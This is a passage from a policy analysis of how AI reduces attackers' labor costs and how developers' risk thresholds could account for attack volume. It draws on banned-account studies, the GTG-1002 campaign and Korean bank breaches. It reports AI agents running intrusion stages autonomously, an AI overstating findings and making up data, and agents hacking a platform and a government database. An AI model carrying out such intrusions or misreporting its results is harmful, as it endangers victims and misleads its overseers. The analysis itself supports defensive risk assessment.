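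Volume uplift was largest for phishing by amateurs and for data theft by slightly more skilled criminals. This fits the cost argument reasonably well, since both crimes have many potential victims. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers who target small companies but had little effect on the number who target large ones, as we would expect from the entry effect. The two ransomware results may not be fully comparable, though, because human experts worked only on the small-company scenario.

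For espionage by the most capable states, attack volume fell when the attackers used the best AI of late 2025. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also point to a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attacks, their simulation calculates an average like this:

**average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6**

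Suppose the most likely number of operations without AI is 10 a year, with a range of 5 to 50. The average is 15.8. If the most likely number with AI is still 10 but the range is only 8 to 12, the average is 10. Volume seems to have fallen by more than a third, even though the most likely number hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave ranges that were too narrow, so the espionage result is poor evidence that AI reduces attacks.

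The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Because volume uplift consists entirely of such quantities, it is probably one of the less reliable results of these models.

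Anyone using the formula also has to decide what counts as one attempt. If a criminal used to send one phishing campaign of 10,000 emails and now uses AI to send ten tailored campaigns of 1,000 emails each, volume uplift is 10 when counting campaigns and 1 when counting emails. The count with AI, the count without it, and the chance of success must all use the same unit.

### Treating extra attacks as a share of existing ones

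Anterola and colleagues took a simpler approach in July 2026. For each of ten types of cyberattack, they multiplied the existing number of attempts by a fraction, *q*, to get the number of attempts that AI adds. Volume uplift is then 1 + *q*.

For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers assume that AI increases the number of attacks by 20 percent for phishing that steals login details (*q* = 0.20), 15 percent for business email fraud, 10 percent for ransomware and 2 percent for attacks on critical infrastructure. They didn't derive these figures from measured savings or a panel of experts.

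For business email fraud, which includes fake invoices, the model starts with two million attempts a year. With *q* at 0.15, AI adds 300,000 attempts. A fifth of these succeed and do $250,000 of harm each, for a total of $15 billion. If volume rose fourfold, as it did for the fraudster with a laundering limit, *q* would be 3 and the additional harm would be 20 times as large. Anterola and colleagues chose the starting values to add up to an outside estimate of total cybercrime damage, so the dollar amounts deserve little confidence, but the comparison still shows how heavily the result depends on *q*.

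A large labor saving can be consistent with a *q* of 0.15. Most fraudsters might not use AI, or might already be limited by something other than labor, such as how much money they can launder. An analyst who chooses a value that low should say which explanation applies, because slow adoption tends to be temporary, while a laundering limit could last for years.

Anterola and colleagues consider their estimates of attack volume conservative. They reason that multiplying existing attacks by a fraction makes sense while people do most of the work, because the number of attackers then limits the number of attacks. If AI can run whole attacks by itself, one person could launch far more attempts than before, and volume may come to depend on AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

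The fraud example shows how this could happen. With AI, each attempt still takes half an hour of the fraudster's time, so someone working 2,000 hours a year can make at most 4,000 attempts, however cheap AI becomes. If the AI could do everything except move the money, which takes an average of 0.1 hours per attempt, the same person could make 20,000. If it could do that too, the fraudster's working hours would no longer limit the number of attempts. The remaining limits, such as the price of computing, the number of victims and the capacity to launder money, don't depend much on how many people want to be fraudsters.

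### How defenders and attackers respond

Both models hold defenses fixed. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI doesn't help defenders, but acknowledge that this is least realistic for high-volume crimes such as phishing and business email fraud, because they judge defenders' AI to be most mature there. These crimes account for about 73 percent of the added harm in their model. If defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total added harm would fall by a little over half.

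A defender's response can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks without reducing the number of attempts. Suppose companies notice the increase in fake invoices and start phoning suppliers before changing any bank details, which cuts the fraudster's chance of success from 5 percent to 1 percent. With AI and a $40,000 budget, the fraudster still makes 1,600 attempts, but only 16 succeed. That is 16 times as many attempts as before, but only about three times as many successes as the original five. The companies also have to pay for the phone calls, which a count of successful frauds doesn't include.

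A fraudster without AI would now have to spend the whole $40,000 for a single success, so the fraudster with AI is still 16 times as productive. But an analyst who wants to know how much fraud has increased since AI arrived should compare the 16 successes with the original five, not with the single success possible without AI against the new defenses.

Multiplying separate estimates also ignores how the terms in these models affect each other. If an attack becomes very profitable, more people will attempt it, each may attempt it more often, and they may spend more effort on every attempt, so simple models can underestimate the increase in attacks. They can also overestimate it, because attackers tend to go after the easiest targets first and later attempts may succeed less often.

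There is still a case for keeping the models simple. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and separate estimates show where they disagree. Each link between two terms would also require another uncertain estimate. A reasonable compromise is to run the calculation several times under different assumptions about bottlenecks and defenses and report the range. For the fraudster with AI and a $40,000 budget, the range would run from five successes a year, if laundering was already the limit, to 80, if the budget is the only limit.

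The calculation should also account for how better defenses change which victims are worth attacking. Once companies start making phone calls, each success costs the fraudster with AI $2,500 instead of $500. Victims worth less than $2,500 are no longer profitable, so better defenses can undo part of the entry effect. How much they undo depends on how many small companies make the calls.

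## Checking the estimate against recorded attacks

For the fraudster with AI and a $40,000 budget, the estimate was between five and 80 successful frauds a year, depending on the bottleneck. Records of real attacks can help narrow such a range. Police, banks, security firms and AI companies all keep them, but mostly record the number of attacks or victims and rarely the hours an attacker worked. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance how cheaper labor would change the records, and what they would expect to find if it had no effect.

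### What cheaper labor should change

If AI saves attackers a lot of labor, five signs should show up. Each of them can also have another cause.

| Sign | Why saved labor would produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| More victims per operator | Each attack takes less of the operator's time | One software flaw that works on many targets |
| Smaller crews | AI does work that members used to do | Arrests, or more use of contractors |
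| Smaller or less profitable targets | Cheaper attacks pay off against them | Large targets have improved their defenses |
| Shorter attacks | AI works faster than people and needs no sleep | Attackers hurry because defenders notice them sooner |
| Unchanged techniques | AI does familiar work more cheaply | AI makes no difference |

The last sign means little by itself, because techniques would also stay the same if AI were useless to attackers. It is more informative when it appears with one of the others. For example, if operators use the same techniques as before but each reaches far more victims, they are probably getting throughput uplift.

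The clearest evidence against a large effect would be flat attack volumes despite wide use of AI. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how many attackers use AI. Suppose it lets a fraudster make four times as many attempts. If 5 percent of fraudsters use it this way, total attempts rise by only 15 percent, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. If all of them do, total attempts quadruple, and a flat count would be very hard to reconcile with the estimate.

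Phishing counts stayed fairly flat until 2024, possibly because attackers were slow to adopt AI. That explanation is much weaker now. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a warning from Google's security researchers that every attacker probably uses AI "in some capacity." That phrase covers both a scammer who has a chatbot fix the grammar in one email and a hacker who sends agents into hundreds of networks. Only the second would make much difference to attack volume, so analysts need to know what attackers use AI for as well as how many use it.

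### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

The most detailed public data on what attackers do with AI come from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, and found 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

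These accounts were only some of those that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic had enough detail about their activity to match it to the catalog. The sample probably excludes attackers who asked only one vague question or used another company's model.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflected the threat from the user, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflected how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for tools that can automate actions. The last 30 reflected actual or potential impact. Claude graded the users' technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools.

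The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. If the accounts split evenly between the two halves, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than seven percentage points, so it is very unlikely to explain a rise of almost 23 points.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. As a rough calculation, suppose a third of malicious accounts were higher-risk throughout the year, and Anthropic was at first equally likely to catch and document both kinds. For better detection to explain the whole rise, a higher-risk account would have to become about 2.5 times as likely as a low-risk one to end up in the sample. That would be a big change in six months, but it is possible for a company that was actively looking for dangerous users.

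The accounts' activities changed too. Looking up accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9 percent, and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Tool and malware development fell by 12 percent, and phishing fell by 8.6 percent. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But operations inside a network were still uncommon. Of the 832 accounts, 54 used Claude to move between computers in a victim's network, while 560 used it to develop malware.

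None of this measures volume uplift. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the figures they report are shares of a selected sample. The share of higher-risk accounts could rise while the total number of attackers fell. The data also lack a comparison group of attackers without AI, and the risk score doesn't measure the number of victims or hours. A better model could raise scores even if attackers behaved exactly as before, because part of the score depends on what the model can contribute.

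The more useful finding for measuring saved labor is that a list of techniques leaves out how much of an attack was automated. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, even as risk scores rose. The highest-scoring attacker was a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose spying campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software that let Claude Code run many stages of an attack in sequence and choose its next steps without waiting for a person.

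ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of automation. A hacker who breaks into one server by hand and a hacker whose agents break into 50 can have the same list of techniques. Like a capability baseline, the list records what an attacker can do, but not how often or how much human work it takes. Guru and colleagues want the catalog to add categories for autonomous behavior, which would help, but analysts would still need the number of targets and the hours of human work.

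The GTG-1002 campaign gives at least a rough indication of the labor saved. Kaplan (2026), in *NSA official turned founder*, recounts Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organizations. If those percentages reflect hours, the same operators could have handled five to ten times as many targets as they could by hand. The real saving was probably smaller, because the AI often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so someone had to check its work.

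### Speed without new abilities

Security firms often describe AI's effect on attacks in almost the same words. *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) reports ReliaQuest's finding that AI helped attackers achieve more with less effort without fundamentally changing how intrusions work. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a roundup of research published around the Black Hat security conference in August. Phishing, stolen passwords and badly configured systems were still among the main problems.

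This is good news under a capability baseline, because defenders already know these attacks and AI has added nothing to what attackers can do. But the same finding means that attacks that already work now take less labor, which is a warning under a labor baseline.

| Finding | Reading with a capability baseline | Reading with a labor baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers do more with less effort, using familiar methods | No new threat | Each attack costs less, so there may be more of them |
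| The median banned account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year | Attackers' range of techniques hasn't grown | The number of targets per attacker is still unknown |
| One attacker built and launched a large password theft campaign in under six hours | Password theft is an old crime | One person may be able to run campaigns far more often |

A company choosing its defenses can mostly rely on the first reading. Calling a supplier before changing its bank details stops a fake invoice whether a person or a model wrote it, so ReliaQuest tells security teams that they don't need a separate strategy for AI. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the second reading, because the harm depends on how many fake invoices go out.

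Google's reports show how these descriptions have changed over the past year. In November 2025, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity, and that some had deployed malware that used AI to change its behavior while running. That is at least a new kind of tool, so "speed but no new abilities" was already slightly too simple.

The next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) nevertheless emphasized productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May, Google described a shift toward using AI on an industrial scale. By November, it was reporting that attackers increasingly used systems of several autonomous AI agents.

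These descriptions of what Google's analysts saw don't include a rate, so a reader can't tell from "industrial scale" whether the volume uplift is 1.2 or 12. But they do make it much harder to argue that criminals have yet to adopt the technology.

The six-hour campaign in the table comes from Google's September report. According to CyberInsider, Google attributed it to a single attacker who wanted money and used a system of several agents. The report drew on investigations of break-ins, Google's tracking of known attackers and activity that its platforms detected. Six hours is elapsed time, so the attacker may have worked for much less than that. The figure also has no baseline to compare it with. Without AI, the same attacker might have needed two days or two months.

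### One operator and seven lenders

The break-ins at South Korean lenders in late September and early October 2026 nearly match the pattern a labor baseline predicts. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that attackers exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Officials believe the attackers used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates security testing.

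The count of seven depends on what qualifies as a victim. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) lists five institutions that reported breaches and two more that found signs of an attempt but no confirmed leak. Other failed attempts may have gone unnoticed, so the true success rate is probably lower than five in seven.

The campaign may have had more than one operator. The security firm CrowdStrike traced it partly through the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools. In one session, someone asked for a résumé describing the results of the hacking and included details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that these details do not definitively identify the attacker. Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind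 bank cyberattacks* (2026), published the same day, reports that police were still examining whether an individual or an organized group was responsible.

If one person carried out the attacks, the case fits several of the signs. That person reached at least five institutions within about two weeks, and Kaplan describes the techniques as established. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told Lee that human hackers would need weeks, if not months, to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

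Lim's estimate doesn't specify the number of hackers or their weekly hours, but it allows a rough illustration. A team of four working 40 hours a week for six weeks would spend 960 hours. One person working 60 hours a week for two weeks would spend 120, an eighth as much. Different assumptions about the team could easily make the ratio 3 or 30, and neither total includes the time the attacker spent learning to use the tools.

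The case doesn't fit the prediction about smaller targets, because several victims were major banks. However, the attacker got in through supporting networks with weaker security, and the damage was limited. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. A breach at the retailer Coupang a year earlier affected 33 million people, almost 500 times as many as at all the lenders combined. The amount of data stolen is evidently a poor measure of the labor an attacker saved.

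Whether this was throughput uplift or capability uplift depends on what the attacker could have done without AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made it possible to hack even without specialized skills, which would make this capability uplift. But The Straits Times reported that the username in the résumé request also appeared in research on software flaws and in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. That suggests the attacker had some experience, unless AI did most of that work too. Kaplan quotes an official at the Korea Financial Security Institute as saying that a hacker had used the AI as a tool and that it hadn't acted on its own.

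A completion test with novices could have given some warning if the attacker was a novice. But the attacker may have already known how to break into a bank's supporting network, in which case a test with similarly skilled people might have shown no uplift.

The attacker may also have had trouble selling the stolen data. Kaplan writes that the operator asked Claude where it might be sold. Someone with a reliable buyer wouldn't need to ask, so perhaps the break-ins took little work with AI but making money from them was still hard. In that case the number of institutions hacked would overstate how much the attacker gained, though customers' data would be exposed either way.

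One striking case can't establish how common such attacks are, because journalists and security firms pay much more attention to a possible lone hacker who breaks into several banks than to a lone hacker who spends two weeks with the same tools and fails. The case shows that an operator with 2026 tools can reach several well-known institutions in a short time. An estimate of volume uplift is wrong if it rules this out, but assuming that every hacker can do it would require much more evidence.

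### Why attack counts are hard to read

Counts of attacks should show whether such cases are becoming common, but each source misses some attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) recorded a 43 percent rise in hands-on intrusions at financial institutions worldwide over two years, or about 20 percent a year. In a hands-on intrusion, the attacker directs the attack inside the victim's network instead of leaving it to preset malware. If AI caused the whole increase and nothing else changed, volume uplift would be 1.43.

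That figure is far below the 16-fold increase that the fraudster's budget would allow, and well above the 10 percent that Anterola and colleagues assumed for ransomware. But both comparisons are weak evidence. Intrusions might have fallen without AI, which would make the true uplift larger, or risen anyway, which would make it smaller. CrowdStrike also points to attackers exploiting trusted identities and online business software, which doesn't require AI. A security firm's count can also grow because the firm has more customers or better sensors.

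Official complaint totals avoid that problem, but they depend on victims reporting the fraud. Suppose a country has 100,000 frauds a year and victims report 10 percent of them, producing 10,000 complaints. If AI raises the number of frauds to 115,000 while the reporting rate falls to 8.7 percent, the country still records about 10,000 complaints.

Underreporting may be worst where saved labor has the largest effect. In an earlier example, a fraudster who had been taking $10,000 from each of five companies also began taking $1,000 from each of 75 smaller ones. If half of the larger companies complain but only 5 percent of the smaller ones do, expected complaints rise 2.5-fold, from 2.5 to 6.25 a year, while frauds rise 16-fold.

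Analysts can partly check whether AI has made small victims worth attacking by looking at the size of losses. If it has, complaints should rise faster than the total amount lost, and the typical loss should fall. A fraud survey of a random sample of companies would be better, because it would include victims who never complained.

AI use often leaves no trace. A victim can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote an email. In the Korean case, CrowdStrike learned a lot from the attacker's coding sessions, which victims rarely get to see. The attacker had also used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the Grok family, according to Lee. A developer that studied only its own banned accounts would see part of such an operation or none of it.

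An intrusion can also involve AI without saving labor for any criminal. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Smalley reports, and Australian officials said in September that OpenAI agents had hacked the country's Medicare database. These incidents shouldn't go into an estimate of how many more attacks criminals can carry out.

Better defenses can hide an increase in attempted attacks, especially when a count includes only successful ones. Defenders are also using AI on a large scale. THE Journal reports that Palo Alto Networks' automated system NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all previously unreported. When developers fix such flaws in time, attackers have fewer to use.

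Police action also changes the counts. Korean police assigned 28 investigators to the bank cases, and an arrest could stop an operator whose tools would have allowed many more attacks. A drop in attacks after an arrest shows that the police work succeeded, but it is very weak evidence of how much labor AI saves. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing crimes or countries with similar policing, or by noting the dates of major arrests and shutdowns beside the counts.

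Many organizations that publish these findings sell protection against attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside Google's AI defense product. CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest also sell security services. Kaplan runs a company that employs human security testers, so he has a reason to emphasize that human judgment still matters.

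These interests affect which numbers the firms publish and how they describe them, but they don't make the findings false, and the firms have data that nobody else has. A concrete observation, such as the number of institutions that reported a breach, deserves more weight than a phrase like "industrial scale." ReliaQuest's advice that companies need no separate AI strategy also deserves some extra weight, because a firm trying to frighten customers would have little reason to give it.

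Investigators could make future records much more useful by noting, for each solved case, how many people took part, roughly how many hours they worked, how many targets they tried, how many attacks succeeded and what they used AI for. Even 50 such cases from 2023 and 50 from 2026 would allow a direct comparison of victims per operator. The comparison would be imperfect because police are more likely to catch operators who attack many victims. But if that bias stayed about the same and the median rose from three victims to 12, the rise would be difficult to explain without throughput uplift.

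## Writing a risk threshold that counts saved labor

An estimate of how many extra attacks a model allows is of little use until the developer decides how many are too many. AI developers decide this by setting risk thresholds, which are levels of danger at which they must add safeguards, limit access or stop. If a threshold covers only new abilities, a model that makes fraud 16 times cheaper can stay below it.

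This criticism only partly applies to OpenAI and Meta, because their frameworks already mention cost and scale. It is less clear whether their tests measure either.

### How OpenAI and Meta word the comparison

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to a "net new" outcome, meaning one that could not be achieved "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests tools from 2021 as the comparison. This definition is broader than a capability baseline because it includes outcomes that were already possible at a higher cost. For example, a fraud that costs $500 per success with AI but cost $8,000 with 2021 tools would qualify.

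OpenAI then sets two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical, which roughly correspond to throughput uplift and capability uplift. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations," and OpenAI's concerns at this level include a larger volume of existing attacks. It reaches Critical if it can attack many well-protected systems through previously unknown flaws without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

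OpenAI hasn't described the High level consistently. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes it as the ability to create working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to help with complex and stealthy intrusions. This description doesn't mention the volume of attacks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice, again accounts for attack volume. The second of its three cyber tiers includes models that can scale up existing attacks, but that tier's examples also mention "technical novelty." The lowest tier includes material help with known methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organizations. A model that lets one person run a familiar attack on hundreds of companies could plausibly belong in either tier.

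In its first framework, Meta (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates whole scams for much less than the same services cost on the black market. The black-market price is a kind of labor baseline, but an unstable one, because it falls if the criminals who sell these services start using AI themselves. A new model then seems to save less.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, the test is instead whether scams can run at much larger scale for "significantly less cost and/or time" than is feasible without frontier AI. Previously, a model reached Meta's highest risk level only if a threat scenario would not occur without it, but now it can be enough for the model to be a material factor. Meta also relaxed its response to a high rating, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

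| Framework | Comparison | Where cost or volume comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Existing tools without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 | The "net new" test and the High cyber level |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Publicly available resources, in the lowest cyber tier | The middle cyber tier |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools and black-market prices | The cost of intrusions, finding software flaws and running scams |
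| Meta, 2026 | What is feasible without frontier AI | The cost or time of the same three activities |

None of these passages specifies how much cheaper an attack has to become. "Significantly" could mean a saving of 30 percent or 99 percent.

### What the evaluations measure

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it was the first model the company rated Critical under its thresholds. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

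The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is mainly about which systems Astra can break into. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is suitable for the Critical level, but it doesn't show how much work Astra would save a hacker who could already find and exploit such flaws.

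Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any of them lets it run arbitrary code. Suppose one model succeeds on every attempt, at $10 per attempt, and another succeeds on one of its five attempts at each flaw, at $100 per attempt. Both would score 100 percent, but a success would cost $10 with the first model and $500 with the second.

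OpenAI reports that on a newer set of 20 flaws, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens, the pieces of text developers usually charge for. This compares the two models' running costs, but to estimate saved labor, OpenAI would also have to know how long skilled people take to exploit the same flaws with 2021 tools, and how much of a person's time Astra needs while it works.

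Success rates also become less informative as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100 percent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A future model can't improve on those scores, but it could do the same work for a tenth of the price, and only a measure of cost would show the change.

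Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. This screen is cautious, because a model would need only a 13 percent chance of success per try to reach 75 percent if all challenges were equally hard and the tries were independent. But the screen doesn't distinguish that model from one with a 90 percent chance, which would need about one try per success instead of nearly eight.

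Models that reach the 75 percent mark undergo harder tests. One checks whether the model can automate any step that currently limits attackers, which is fairly close to a labor baseline. The result would be more useful if it included how many hours each step takes, since some steps take far more labor than others.

For scams, Meta and outside experts look for the largest bottlenecks, then design a test for each capability that might remove one. This approach is sensible and could detect the laundering limits that matter so much for fraud. However, the framework sets no passing score for these tests and doesn't require anyone to measure hours or cost per success. Meta writes only that its evaluations "may" take monetary costs into account.

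Meta's threshold also doesn't match its definition of an uplift study. The threshold compares an attacker who has AI with one who has no general-purpose AI, but the definition lets the control group use existing AI models and takes the ability to complete a task as the outcome. A developer that followed this definition could miss any saving that earlier models already provided.

### How severity limits leave out volume

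A threshold can take the cost of an attack into account and still exclude cheap, frequent crimes because each one does too little damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage." Taken literally, "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion.

If cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year and AI raises that by 10 percent, the extra $50 billion is a quarter of the $200 billion minimum. Estimates of total damage are very uncertain, so it helps to try other starting values.

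| Yearly damage without the increase | Damage added by a 10 percent rise | Rise needed to add $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 200 percent |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | 40 percent |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 20 percent |

A 10 percent rise falls short of the threshold in every row. But OpenAI's definition doesn't include a time period. An extra $50 billion a year adds up to $200 billion after four years, so the same rise in crime could be below or above the threshold depending on how many years are counted.

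OpenAI's framework still covers hacking despite the severity limit, because the company already tracks cybersecurity and lists attack volume among the risks. The limit matters more for crimes such as invoice fraud, which don't clearly belong to any of the three tracked categories. It could also affect how OpenAI judges its safeguards, since they must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

Both companies also require a catastrophe to be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which makes it even harder for a large volume of small attacks to count. Ten million frauds of $5,000 each would total $50 billion, but they would happen over months, and banks could return some of the money.

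The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower limit. OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A ransomware attack that shuts down a large hospital chain might qualify. A $5,000 fraud is 1/200,000 of the damage threshold, and ten million such frauds would count as separate incidents unless OpenAI or a regulator treats a whole campaign as one. The definition can also cover other kinds of severe harm, but it gives no figure for damage spread over many incidents.

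Limits like these make sense because safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, and societies already have police, banks and insurers to deal with fraud. A 10 percent rise in fraud probably wouldn't overwhelm those institutions, whereas a pandemic could overwhelm the ones that would have to respond to it. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Meta likewise leaves gradual or partly reversible harms to other processes.

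But neither explanation includes a limit on how much extra fraud would be acceptable. If the limit is $50 billion a year, developers should have to defend that figure in public.

### A sample threshold

OpenAI already has a threshold that counts saved labor, though it applies to the company's own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Both definitions include an actor and a reference year, and the second also specifies how much faster the work must be.

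A threshold for invoice fraud could have the same parts. The figures below are illustrative, and a developer or government would need to choose its own.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Attack and actor | Invoice fraud by groups of one to five people who could already commit it without AI |
| Reference | The same kinds of groups using tools from the end of 2021 against today's defenses |
| Cost per success | The model, combined with other available tools, reduces it at least tenfold. The cost includes failed attempts, checking the AI's work and moving the money |
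| Volume | There is at least a one-in-four chance that the cheaper fraud adds $10 billion a year in losses worldwide, over all incidents |
| Evidence | Timed attempts with and without the model, with its safeguards off; results in hours and in dollars at several wages; volume estimates for several possible bottlenecks; a comparison with recorded frauds; outside review |
| Response | If both the cost and the volume conditions hold, the developer adds safeguards until at least one of them no longer does |

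A saved-labor threshold would supplement a capability threshold. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen should require safeguards even if it saves experts no time.

The two conditions compensate for each other's weaknesses. Researchers can measure cost fairly directly, but a large saving on a crime that hardly anyone commits does little harm. The volume of crime is closer to what we care about, but estimating it takes a lot of guesswork. If a tenfold saving is required first, developers have to estimate volume only for models that substantially change the economics of the crime.

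Because the 2021 tools don't change, researchers could also reuse the expensive half of the study, the group without AI, when they test later models. Suppose they want about 20 successes in each group and 5 percent of attempts succeed, so each group needs 400 attempts. At ten hours each, the group without AI would work 4,000 hours, which costs $160,000 at $40 an hour. The group with AI would work only 200 hours. Researchers would still have to recruit similar people for each new group with AI, and repeat the half without AI when defenses change. Comparing groups recruited at different times is less reliable than random assignment, but much better than having no labor measurement when a new model comes out.

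Even 400 attempts per group would leave a wide margin of error. With about 20 successes in each group and a measured saving of 16-fold, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 9-fold to 29-fold, and that range ignores variation in hours. The threshold should therefore use the best estimate. If the developer had to act only when the whole range was above tenfold, a small study would always lead to release.

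### Applying it to invoice fraud

Suppose invoice fraud costs companies $5 billion a year without AI, and a new model cuts fraudsters' cost per successful fraud from $8,000 to $500. The cost condition holds, but whether the volume condition holds depends on what limits the fraudsters. Analysts in this example consider three possibilities.

| What happens | Chance | Added losses per year |
|---|---|---|
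| Fraudsters are already at their laundering limit | 40 percent | $0 |
| A fifth of fraudsters use the model, and their successes rise fourfold | 20 percent | $3 billion |
| All fraudsters use the model, and their successes rise fourfold | 40 percent | $15 billion |

Under the sample wording, the developer has to act because there is a 40 percent chance of losing more than $10 billion. A $10 billion threshold based on the average would not have required action, because the average added loss is $6.6 billion. Neither rule is obviously right, so developers should choose one before they see the results.

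OpenAI has sometimes applied a stricter rule, treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so. This is reasonable for something testers can check, such as whether a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw. It would work badly for attack volume, because analysts can almost never rule out a large increase. Every capable model would be treated as having crossed the threshold, whatever the study found.

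Safeguards can be judged by the same measure as the model. The saving falls back to tenfold only if the cost per success rises from $500 to $800, or from $25 to $40 per attempt. Refusals and account bans would be just enough if they added 23 minutes of the fraudster's time to each attempt. This test is more demanding than counting how many harmful requests a model refuses, because a refusal that the fraudster gets around in ten seconds adds almost nothing to the cost of the attack.

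The calculation assumes that the fraudster can't switch to an equally useful open model. If one exists, the threshold would still show that fraud had become cheaper, but banks and companies would have to provide the remedy.

### The case against a labor threshold

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these quantities well enough. Meta wrote in 2025 that the science of evaluation was too weak to give definitive numbers for uplift, and left the judgment to experts and senior managers. Volume is harder to estimate than uplift on a single task. A developer that wants to release a model can also always find a reason to expect a tight bottleneck.

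But a judgment without numbers is just as uncertain and is harder to criticize. In the example above, an outsider who thinks fraudsters can easily expand their laundering can change the 40 percent in the first row and see whether the decision changes. There is no equivalent way to check a manager's opinion that the saving isn't "significant." Outside review and a published method would limit how far a developer could skew the estimate, though they wouldn't make it precise.

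The cost condition, used alone, would also cause false alarms. Invoice fraud consists largely of office work, such as finding out who handles a company's payments and writing polite emails about bank details. A model that makes ordinary office work ten times faster will probably make this crime about ten times cheaper too. Nearly every good general-purpose model would therefore meet the condition because it is useful for office work.

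The volume condition would stop many of these alarms, since most crimes that become cheaper won't add $10 billion in losses. Analysts should also subtract the losses that defenders prevent with AI they already use, for example by checking invoices faster, but not losses that defenders might prevent someday. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, almost all models will eventually meet the cost condition, so developers will also need the comparison with the best model already available.

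Safeguards also burden innocent users. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems, and it initially limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Such restrictions may be acceptable for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but they would be much harder to justify for help with email.

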